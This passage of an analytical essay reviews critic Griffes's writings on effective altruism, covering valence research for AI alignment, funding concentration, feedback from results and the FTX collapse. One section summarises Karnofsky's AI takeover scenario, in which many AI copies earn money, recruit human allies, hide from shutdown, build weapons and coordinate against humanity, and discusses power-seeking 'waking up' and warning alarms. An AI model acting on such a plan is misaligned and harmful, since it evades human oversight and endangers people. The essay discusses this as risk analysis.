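Since recommending in 2018 that institutions be improved, Griffes had become more aware of the politics involved. In a comment under the list, he compared the reaction of large bureaucracies to reform with an immune response. He argued that few remaining reforms would leave everyone better off, and that even those often look threatening to the people they affect. Efficient institutions may be "robustly useful", as he had earlier said, but a campaign to create them can make powerful enemies, so its effects are harder to predict than he had suggested.

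Leech was curious about another point, that raising people's mental health far above the normal level would reduce existential risk because they would make better decisions. One commenter found a narrower version plausible: if catastrophic weapons become cheaper, a world with fewer unhinged people is less likely to end in disaster. But as the commenter saw, that may be an argument for helping the people who are most unwell, and Griffes's claim is about everyone else. His claim needs evidence that people who are already healthy would make better decisions about things like AI if they felt much better still, and he gave none in the list. He returned to the idea when somebody later asked what EA could do apart from turning to existential risk, suggesting healing psychological wounds and making people better at coordinating and seeing clearly.

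### Teaching an AI what feels good

Griffes also listed the study of valence as a way to help align AI. He had promoted the idea in October 2020 in *[Link] How understanding valence could help make future AIs safer*, which consists of excerpts from a 2015 blog post by Mike Johnson, then director of the Qualia Research Institute.

Johnson hoped researchers could find the exact pattern in a mind that corresponds to pleasure. If pleasure is a large part of what people value, a precise definition would make it easier to decide what an AI should aim for. Before letting an AI carry out a plan, people could also ask the AI how much of the pattern would be left afterwards, and treat a large fall as a warning. Johnson also wanted a way to detect suffering in experimental AI systems, so that researchers could shut them down.

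A commenter asked whether Johnson's ten reasons could be reduced to one, that an AI with a correct account of what happiness is could create more of it. The reply was that this covered five of the ten. The other five included detecting suffering in AIs and using the research to improve people's own minds.

The argument about suffering AIs is the strongest, because it does not require anyone to control a powerful system. The proposed check works only if the AI answers truthfully, and an AI that people could rely on to do so would already be partly aligned. Defining pleasure also would not make an AI care about it, and an AI that cared only about pleasure might sacrifice much else that people value. Johnson himself warned that the research could be misused for mass emotional manipulation or totalitarian control. So valence research, like Griffes's scheme for cooling the planet, can produce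 useful knowledge that also makes the world more dangerous.

Leech gave no verdict on valence, but another commenter who went through the whole list thought that EA was right to ignore it.

### A reply to Karnofsky

*Some thoughts on "AI could defeat all of us combined"* (June 2023) is Griffes's response to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later helped run Open Philanthropy.

Karnofsky had argued that AI could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. By his estimate, whoever trained the first AI with human-level skills could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The copies could earn money, buy more computers and multiply. They could also recruit human allies, find places where nobody could switch them off, and build weapons. Karnofsky assumed that the AIs would work together against humanity and asked whether they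 could win. He left the question of why they would want to do this for later.

Griffes was grateful to Karnofsky for making the case clearly to sceptical readers. He especially liked the comparison to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, and he planned to use it himself.

His main doubt was about coordination. The AIs would seem to need a central strategist with a constantly updated picture of the world to bribe officials, operate military robots and protect their computers as part of one campaign. Griffes compared this to an AI that plays the board game Diplomacy, but with real countries. This is a good question, because several hundred million AIs are much less dangerous if they cannot act together. But they might coordinate without a central strategist. Copies of the same system would probably reason in similar ways,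 and human revolutions sometimes spread with little central planning.

He also suspected that many arguments about AI risk assume a moment of "waking up", when a system understands its situation well enough to start seeking power. He accepted that this could happen as models improved, but thought it would probably set off a number of alarms. Karnofsky had also expected some warning signs, but doubted that people could rely on them to stop a takeover, since in civil wars people often go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of winning.

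Griffes wanted writers on AI risk to state such assumptions. He complained, for example, that the researcher Joe Carlsmith had combined advanced skills, planning and strategic awareness in the first step of a six-step argument. The complaint is a little unfair, because Carlsmith defined each of the three separately, but a reader could still accept one and doubt another.

In the post, Griffes wrote that reading about AI catastrophe left him physically anxious, and that telling himself to ignore the feeling because the logic was sound had not helped. He concluded that an argument about AI risk can persuade readers intellectually while part of them remains frightened or opposed, so people who make the case need to address more than the intellect. This advice about persuasion leaves open whether the arguments are right.

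He ended with questions for research and said he was "not an AI risk skeptic". He asked what kinds of awareness and planning an AI would need to understand the world as well as the American military does, what alarms would go off along the way, and how likely existing methods were to produce those abilities. Researchers can make progress on these questions by studying and testing AI systems, without predicting the far future, and the answers would help AI safety researchers decide which abilities to watch for.

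## Whether the community could tell if its focus on AI were a mistake

Griffes has also argued that EA is bad at finding out when it is wrong. He was writing about the movement as a whole and hardly mentioned AI, so most of what follows about AI is an inference from his argument.

### One person's share of the money

In June 2019, Griffes estimated how much of EA's money one person controlled. He chose Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy accounted for 78.7% of EA's grants in 2017, and Griffes guessed that Karnofsky was responsible for about 60% of its decisions. He multiplied the two figures and concluded that Karnofsky had decided where 47.2% of EA's money went that year, or $157.4 million. These figures imply that Open Philanthropy gave about $262 million of the roughly $333 million from all EA sources.

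The 78.7% came from data that Rethink Priorities had collected, but Griffes gave no basis for the 60%. One commenter, Evan Gaensbauer, called the result "a wild overestimate from nowhere". Griffes then tried 30% instead, which gives Karnofsky 23.6% of EA's money. He put this at $62.0 million, but halving the percentage should have halved the earlier $157.4 million to $78.7 million. He seems to have taken 23.6% of Open Philanthropy's grants instead of 23.6% of all EA's money. He still thought Karnofsky deserved a sizable share, because he believed Karnofsky gave final approval to every major grant. Gaensbauer replied that approval is only the last step in a decision.

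The total was uncertain too. Peter Hurford, who had supplied the data, said it left out independent donors and groups such as Founders Pledge, which might add tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Another $100 million would cut Karnofsky's share from 47% to 36%, even if Griffes was right about the 60%.

Griffes said his main point did not depend on the exact figure. Open Philanthropy gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Griffes thought they had come to rely on Karnofsky largely through historical accident, and that other arrangements might work better. They could send half their giving through a separate foundation, for example, or reserve a tenth for people who back long shots.

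The most upvoted reply, from Denise Melchin, objected that the money belonged to the donors, not the EA community. Griffes quoted Moskovitz, who had written that he and Tuna were only stewards of money that "belongs to the world". Ozzie Gooen defended the existing arrangement, writing that Open Philanthropy already backed long shots such as AI risk, and that a rival would struggle to hire because so much of the best talent already worked at Open Philanthropy. Another commenter wanted Open Philanthropy to hire more researchers, especially ones who disagreed with Karnofsky, because the only strong check on his grants seemed to be review by his colleagues.

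That last suggestion bears most directly on AI. Suppose each funder has a 20% chance of badly overrating AI. If one funder controls all the money, there is a 20% chance that all of it is misspent. With five funders who judge independently, the chance that all five are wrong is about 1 in 3,000. They waste the same amount on average, but their choices differ, and people can ask why. But EA's funders read the same arguments and often know one another, so five of them would be worth fewer than five independent opinions.

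Funding is probably still concentrated, though there seems to be no estimate for 2025 or 2026 comparable to the 78.7%. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave roughly four times as much in 2025 as in 2017, and Karnofsky no longer runs it, so Griffes's figure for him is out of date. According to *A robust earning to give ecosystem is better for EA*, most EA charities now start with a big grant from Open Philanthropy, EA Funds or the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Somebody who wants to start a charity on the premise that EA overrates AI has few places to apply, and one of them, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gives most of its money to AI.

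### Feedback from reality

In early 2021, in *Some preliminaries and a claim*, Griffes accused EA and the overlapping rationalist community of the San Francisco Bay Area of deciding that they could do enormous good without "tight feedback loops with reality". In a tight feedback loop, people act, soon see what happened, and adjust. He named GiveWell, Open Philanthropy and several other institutions, and apologised for his own part in the mistake. He gave no examples, but linked to a long reading list and asked people not to respond until they had read it carefully.

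The post ended with −36 karma and 33 comments. One critic had some sympathy for the claim but objected that Griffes was demanding hours of reading without explaining how any of it supported the claim. Griffes agreed that this was "sorta lazy" but denied that it was bad practice. When the critic pointed to the downvotes, Griffes replied that he and the critic were measuring effectiveness differently. He also asked how the critic was experiencing, in body and mind, the feeling that the reading would be a burden. Another commenter noted that many of the linked posts were themselves very abstract.

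A commenter called jimrandomh helped clarify Griffes's claim by offering him four versions of it. Griffes accepted two: that EA organisations should work harder to get feedback, and that they quietly avoid it by forgetting discouraging news and rewarding positive stories over true ones. He had noticed the same habit in himself. The commenter saw some truth in this, but thought the habit was common everywhere and that EA did fairly well compared with similar organisations. If so, the habit is no reason to trust EA less than other charities, but it could still leave a mistake about AI uncorrected.

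Griffes gave examples two weeks later in *Feedback from where?*, which ended with −15 karma and 27 comments. He complained that Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income, focused on the number of pledges. He said GiveWell and the Against Malaria Foundation counted the nets distributed but not changes in malaria where the nets went. He also said 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, tracked its advising calls and the career changes that followed, but not what its advisees went on to achieve. He thought the people at these organizations meant well but worked in a system that rewarded them for measuring one another's opinions and decisions.

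Several of the organisations replied. Benjamin Todd said 80,000 Hours looked for the career changes that had done the most good, interviewed the people involved and others who could assess their work, and made rough estimates of the value. It also checked a random sample of other changes. He estimated that all this had taken about 5–10% of staff time in recent years. Giving What We Can said it counted money donated as well as pledges.

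One reader downvoted the post for getting basic facts wrong. Griffes said he had described what the organisations focused on, not everything they formally tracked. But he had written that 80,000 Hours tracked calls and plan changes "rather than the long-run impacts", so this defence fails for his most contested example.

Griffes made a stronger case about Founders Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to give away part of their wealth. A researcher there said it evaluated the effects of its grants. Griffes asked for published evaluations of money it had already moved, and the page the researcher linked to did not seem to contain any. Another commenter suggested multiplying the money moved by the estimated effectiveness of each charity. Griffes replied that an estimate made before a grant is different from going back to ask what the charity did with the money. He added that GiveWell basically did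 go back and ask, which softens his earlier complaint about it.

Neither post mentions AI, but one commenter observed that feedback is much harder to get for organisations that work on the far future. Another cited 80,000 Hours' move towards longtermism as evidence that its staff were not merely chasing easy targets. That is fair, but the move also took the organisation into work where results are harder to see. A career adviser can find out whether someone became an AI safety researcher, but not how much safer that made the world.

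Griffes once put a question of this kind to Conjecture, a start-up that works on alignment. The company had published a post about the danger from AI and said it was working on the problem quite directly. Griffes wrote that he had hoped to learn how Conjecture thought its work contributed to alignment overall, and was surprised that the post did not discuss this. The Forum's page of his comments shows replies to many of his other questions but none to this one. Companies leave many comments unanswered, so the lack of a reply is weak evidence about Conjecture. The question was still reasonable, and any funder should ask it before making a grant.

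### What the votes measured

Griffes's third post, *EA capital allocation is an inner ring*, had the worst reception, with −57 karma and 15 comments. Its whole claim is in the title. The phrase "inner ring" comes from a 1944 talk in which C. S. Lewis warned students about the desire to belong to the small group that knows how things are run, and the terror of being left out. Griffes quoted Lewis at length, then left it "as an exercise to the reader" to work out how this applied to EA's funders. He did not mention AI.

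The author of the top comment, which had 69 karma, said that readers would welcome insightful criticism of how EA allocates money, but that this post did not offer any. The commenter asked why anyone else should make the effort to turn Griffes's point into an argument if he would not. Another commenter, toonalfrink, praised him for raising a subject that people in EA tend to avoid, and asked him to add evidence and a recommendation. Griffes called this "basically fair". He said that he had little time, that he was publishing the argument in instalments, and that he wanted people to think for themselves. One person who had read all but one of the linked posts agreed that EA jobs were scarce and desirable, but doubted that this was a damaging criticism, because almost any movement would have the same problem.

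The next day, in *Ben Hoffman and Holden Karnofsky*, Griffes referred readers to Hoffman, another critic, for the evidence. Hoffman had questioned why GiveWell advised Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation in 2015 to fund GiveWell's top charities only in part, when the foundation had billions to give away. Griffes added that Karnofsky and other insiders had come to say less in public and consult fewer people. A commenter thought Karnofsky had been too enthusiastic about transparency at first and had settled on a sensible amount. The commenter also mentioned that staff from GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had answered Hoffman on the Forum, which counts against the idea that insiders ignore such criticism.

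The low scores could mean that EA punishes people who criticise its funders, or that readers disliked posts that made large accusations with little support. The second explanation fits better. Griffes's 2019 post also questioned the concentration of funding and finished with 10 karma. His post on meditation as a cause, an unconventional subject, scored 79 in August 2022. A critic of the inner ring post listed four other fundamental critiques of EA that Forum readers had received well. Leech also thought the low scores were mostly due to Griffes's style. In November 2022, Griffes added a note to the 2021 posts saying that he had written them during a difficult period, and that he still agreed with the basic point but regretted some of the presentation.

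The blogger behind Ineffective Altruism reports a better experience in a comment on *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA*. People in EA regularly invite this critic to speak, and many finish reading even the critic's densest criticisms. The critic has also met some pushback and has sometimes been frightened.

But votes cannot show how many people keep their criticisms to themselves. Someone who hopes for a grant from Coefficient Giving may decide not to publish them. Griffes was running a psychedelic retreat business in 2021, so he probably had less to lose than most.

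### Insiders, outsiders and people who agree

Griffes repeated some of these complaints more clearly in his 2022 list of blind spots. He thought there was a worrying gap between "elite" members in well-funded organisations and everyone else. He accused 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy of managing their image in ways that discouraged internal criticism, and thought EA gave its internal critics little support. He also worried that people drawn to EA had similar personalities. Leech considered the point about personality important and neglected, and was curious about the gap between insiders and outsiders. The list gives no evidence for any of Griffes's claims.

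Griffes did explain another item, that leading organisations drift towards the views of those around them. In a later comment, he argued that people find it hard to check their beliefs against anything objective, so they copy the people around them. His examples were the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington policy institute that he thought was becoming like other Washington think tanks, and Open Philanthropy, which had begun to give in more mainstream ways. Such copying does not explain how EA came to care about AI, because mainstream philanthropists were ignoring the subject in 2015. It may better describe the present danger, since people who advise AI companies, or hope to work for them, could gradually come to share the companies' view of which risks are acceptable. Griffes did not make this last argument.

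He was also pessimistic about competition. When someone said that nobody would stop a rival to EA's central organisations, he predicted that insiders would discourage it privately, exclude its organisers from discussion groups and urge them to join the existing movement. Another commenter offered the counterexample of Probably Good, a career advice charity that competes with 80,000 Hours and has the community's support. Griffes conceded that the example was reasonable, but noted that the charity served a different audience and had consulted 80,000 Hours about its plans.

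An example that does involve AI comes from an article by Zoe Cremer, a researcher and critic of EA, which Griffes shared in *How effective altruists ignored risk* in February 2023. Cremer described a leaked 2019 draft in which the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs EA's main conferences, set out a way to score attendees. The draft gave low scores to people who worked on global poverty or climate change and the highest scores to those who worked on AI or for EA organisations. The person responsible told her that the centre had dropped the idea. A commenter said that companies and charities commonly keep records of promising supporters.

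An abandoned draft is weak evidence of what the centre did, but it does suggest how a community could lose the people most likely to notice a mistake. If those who favour other causes get fewer invitations, the people who remain will increasingly agree about AI and may take this as evidence that they are right. The surveys that find more support for prioritising AI risk among highly engaged members fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that people change their minds as they learn more.

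### The fund that missed its own collapse

Cremer wrote mainly about FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become one of EA's largest donors. Its charitable arm, the Future Fund, made grants to improve the long-term future. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Cremer argued that thinking about the far future makes rationalising easier because it "decouples arguments from verification".

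In the comments, Griffes endorsed a point by the economist Tyler Cowen, who observed that hardly anyone associated with the Future Fund had foreseen the threat to the fund itself, although they were as close to it as anyone could be. Cowen therefore doubted their ability to predict existential risks, which are more distant and far more complex. He preferred to invest in talent and good institutions. Griffes had recommended two similar kinds of work in 2018, but he had also ranked a third, better forecasting, near the top, which fits awkwardly with Cowen's argument.

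Jan Kulveit, another commenter, replied that professional investors such as Sequoia, SoftBank and Temasek had missed the fraud too, despite having a great deal of money at stake and far more expertise in judging companies. Nobody can investigate everything, so it was reasonable for someone with an FTX grant to assume that such investors had done their job.

Griffes thought these investors were a poor comparison. They had been competing to close deals quickly, while people in EA had known Bankman-Fried for years, and some had mentored him. He added that the whole EA project assumes that people in EA can work things out better than established institutions. Kulveit answered that they claim only that the world neglects problems such as poverty and existential risk, not that they are especially good at valuing companies. Lukas Gloor liked Griffes's first argument but thought the second lacked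 substance, for much the same reason as Kulveit. He also found it snarky, and Griffes defended being snarky.

He later said that they had been talking about different people. He was mainly criticizing the leaders who had mentored Bankman-Fried and helped FTX get started, and his case against them is stronger. Ben West (2023), in *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article*, recalls that about half the staff of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's hedge fund, quit in early 2018, himself included. A TIME article, which Young (2023) shared on the Forum in *Time Article Discussion*, reported that people had repeatedly warned EA leaders about Bankman-Fried years before the collapse. MacAskill had recognized the financial danger before the collapse, noting in *EA and the current funding situation* that EA's funding could fall a lot, "especially if FTX crashes", but it is much easier to see that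 a crypto company might fail than that its founder is a fraud.

The collapse is only weak evidence of how well typical members of EA judge risks. Suppose, for illustration, that good judges would miss a fraud like this 80% of the time and poor judges 95% of the time. Someone who had considered the two equally likely should now put the chance that they are poor judges at 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. For leaders who had received warnings, the figures might be 40% and 80%, which would raise the chance to 67%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on which people Griffes had in mind.

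Even the leaders' failure to detect the fraud at FTX is only weak evidence about their judgment on AI. A fraudster hides the evidence, and people find it hard to suspect a friend who is giving them money. Forecasting AI depends more on public evidence about what the systems can do. EA's funders took powerful AI seriously early, and its rapid progress has largely vindicated them. That record is better evidence of their ability to forecast AI than their failure with FTX is, though it does not establish that their grants have made AI safer.

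The conflict of interest in the FTX case carries over to AI safety more easily. People who depended on FTX's money had a reason not to look too closely at where it came from. Many people in AI safety now depend on funders who believe AI is the most important problem, or one of them, so they have a similar reason not to look too closely at whether their own projects help.
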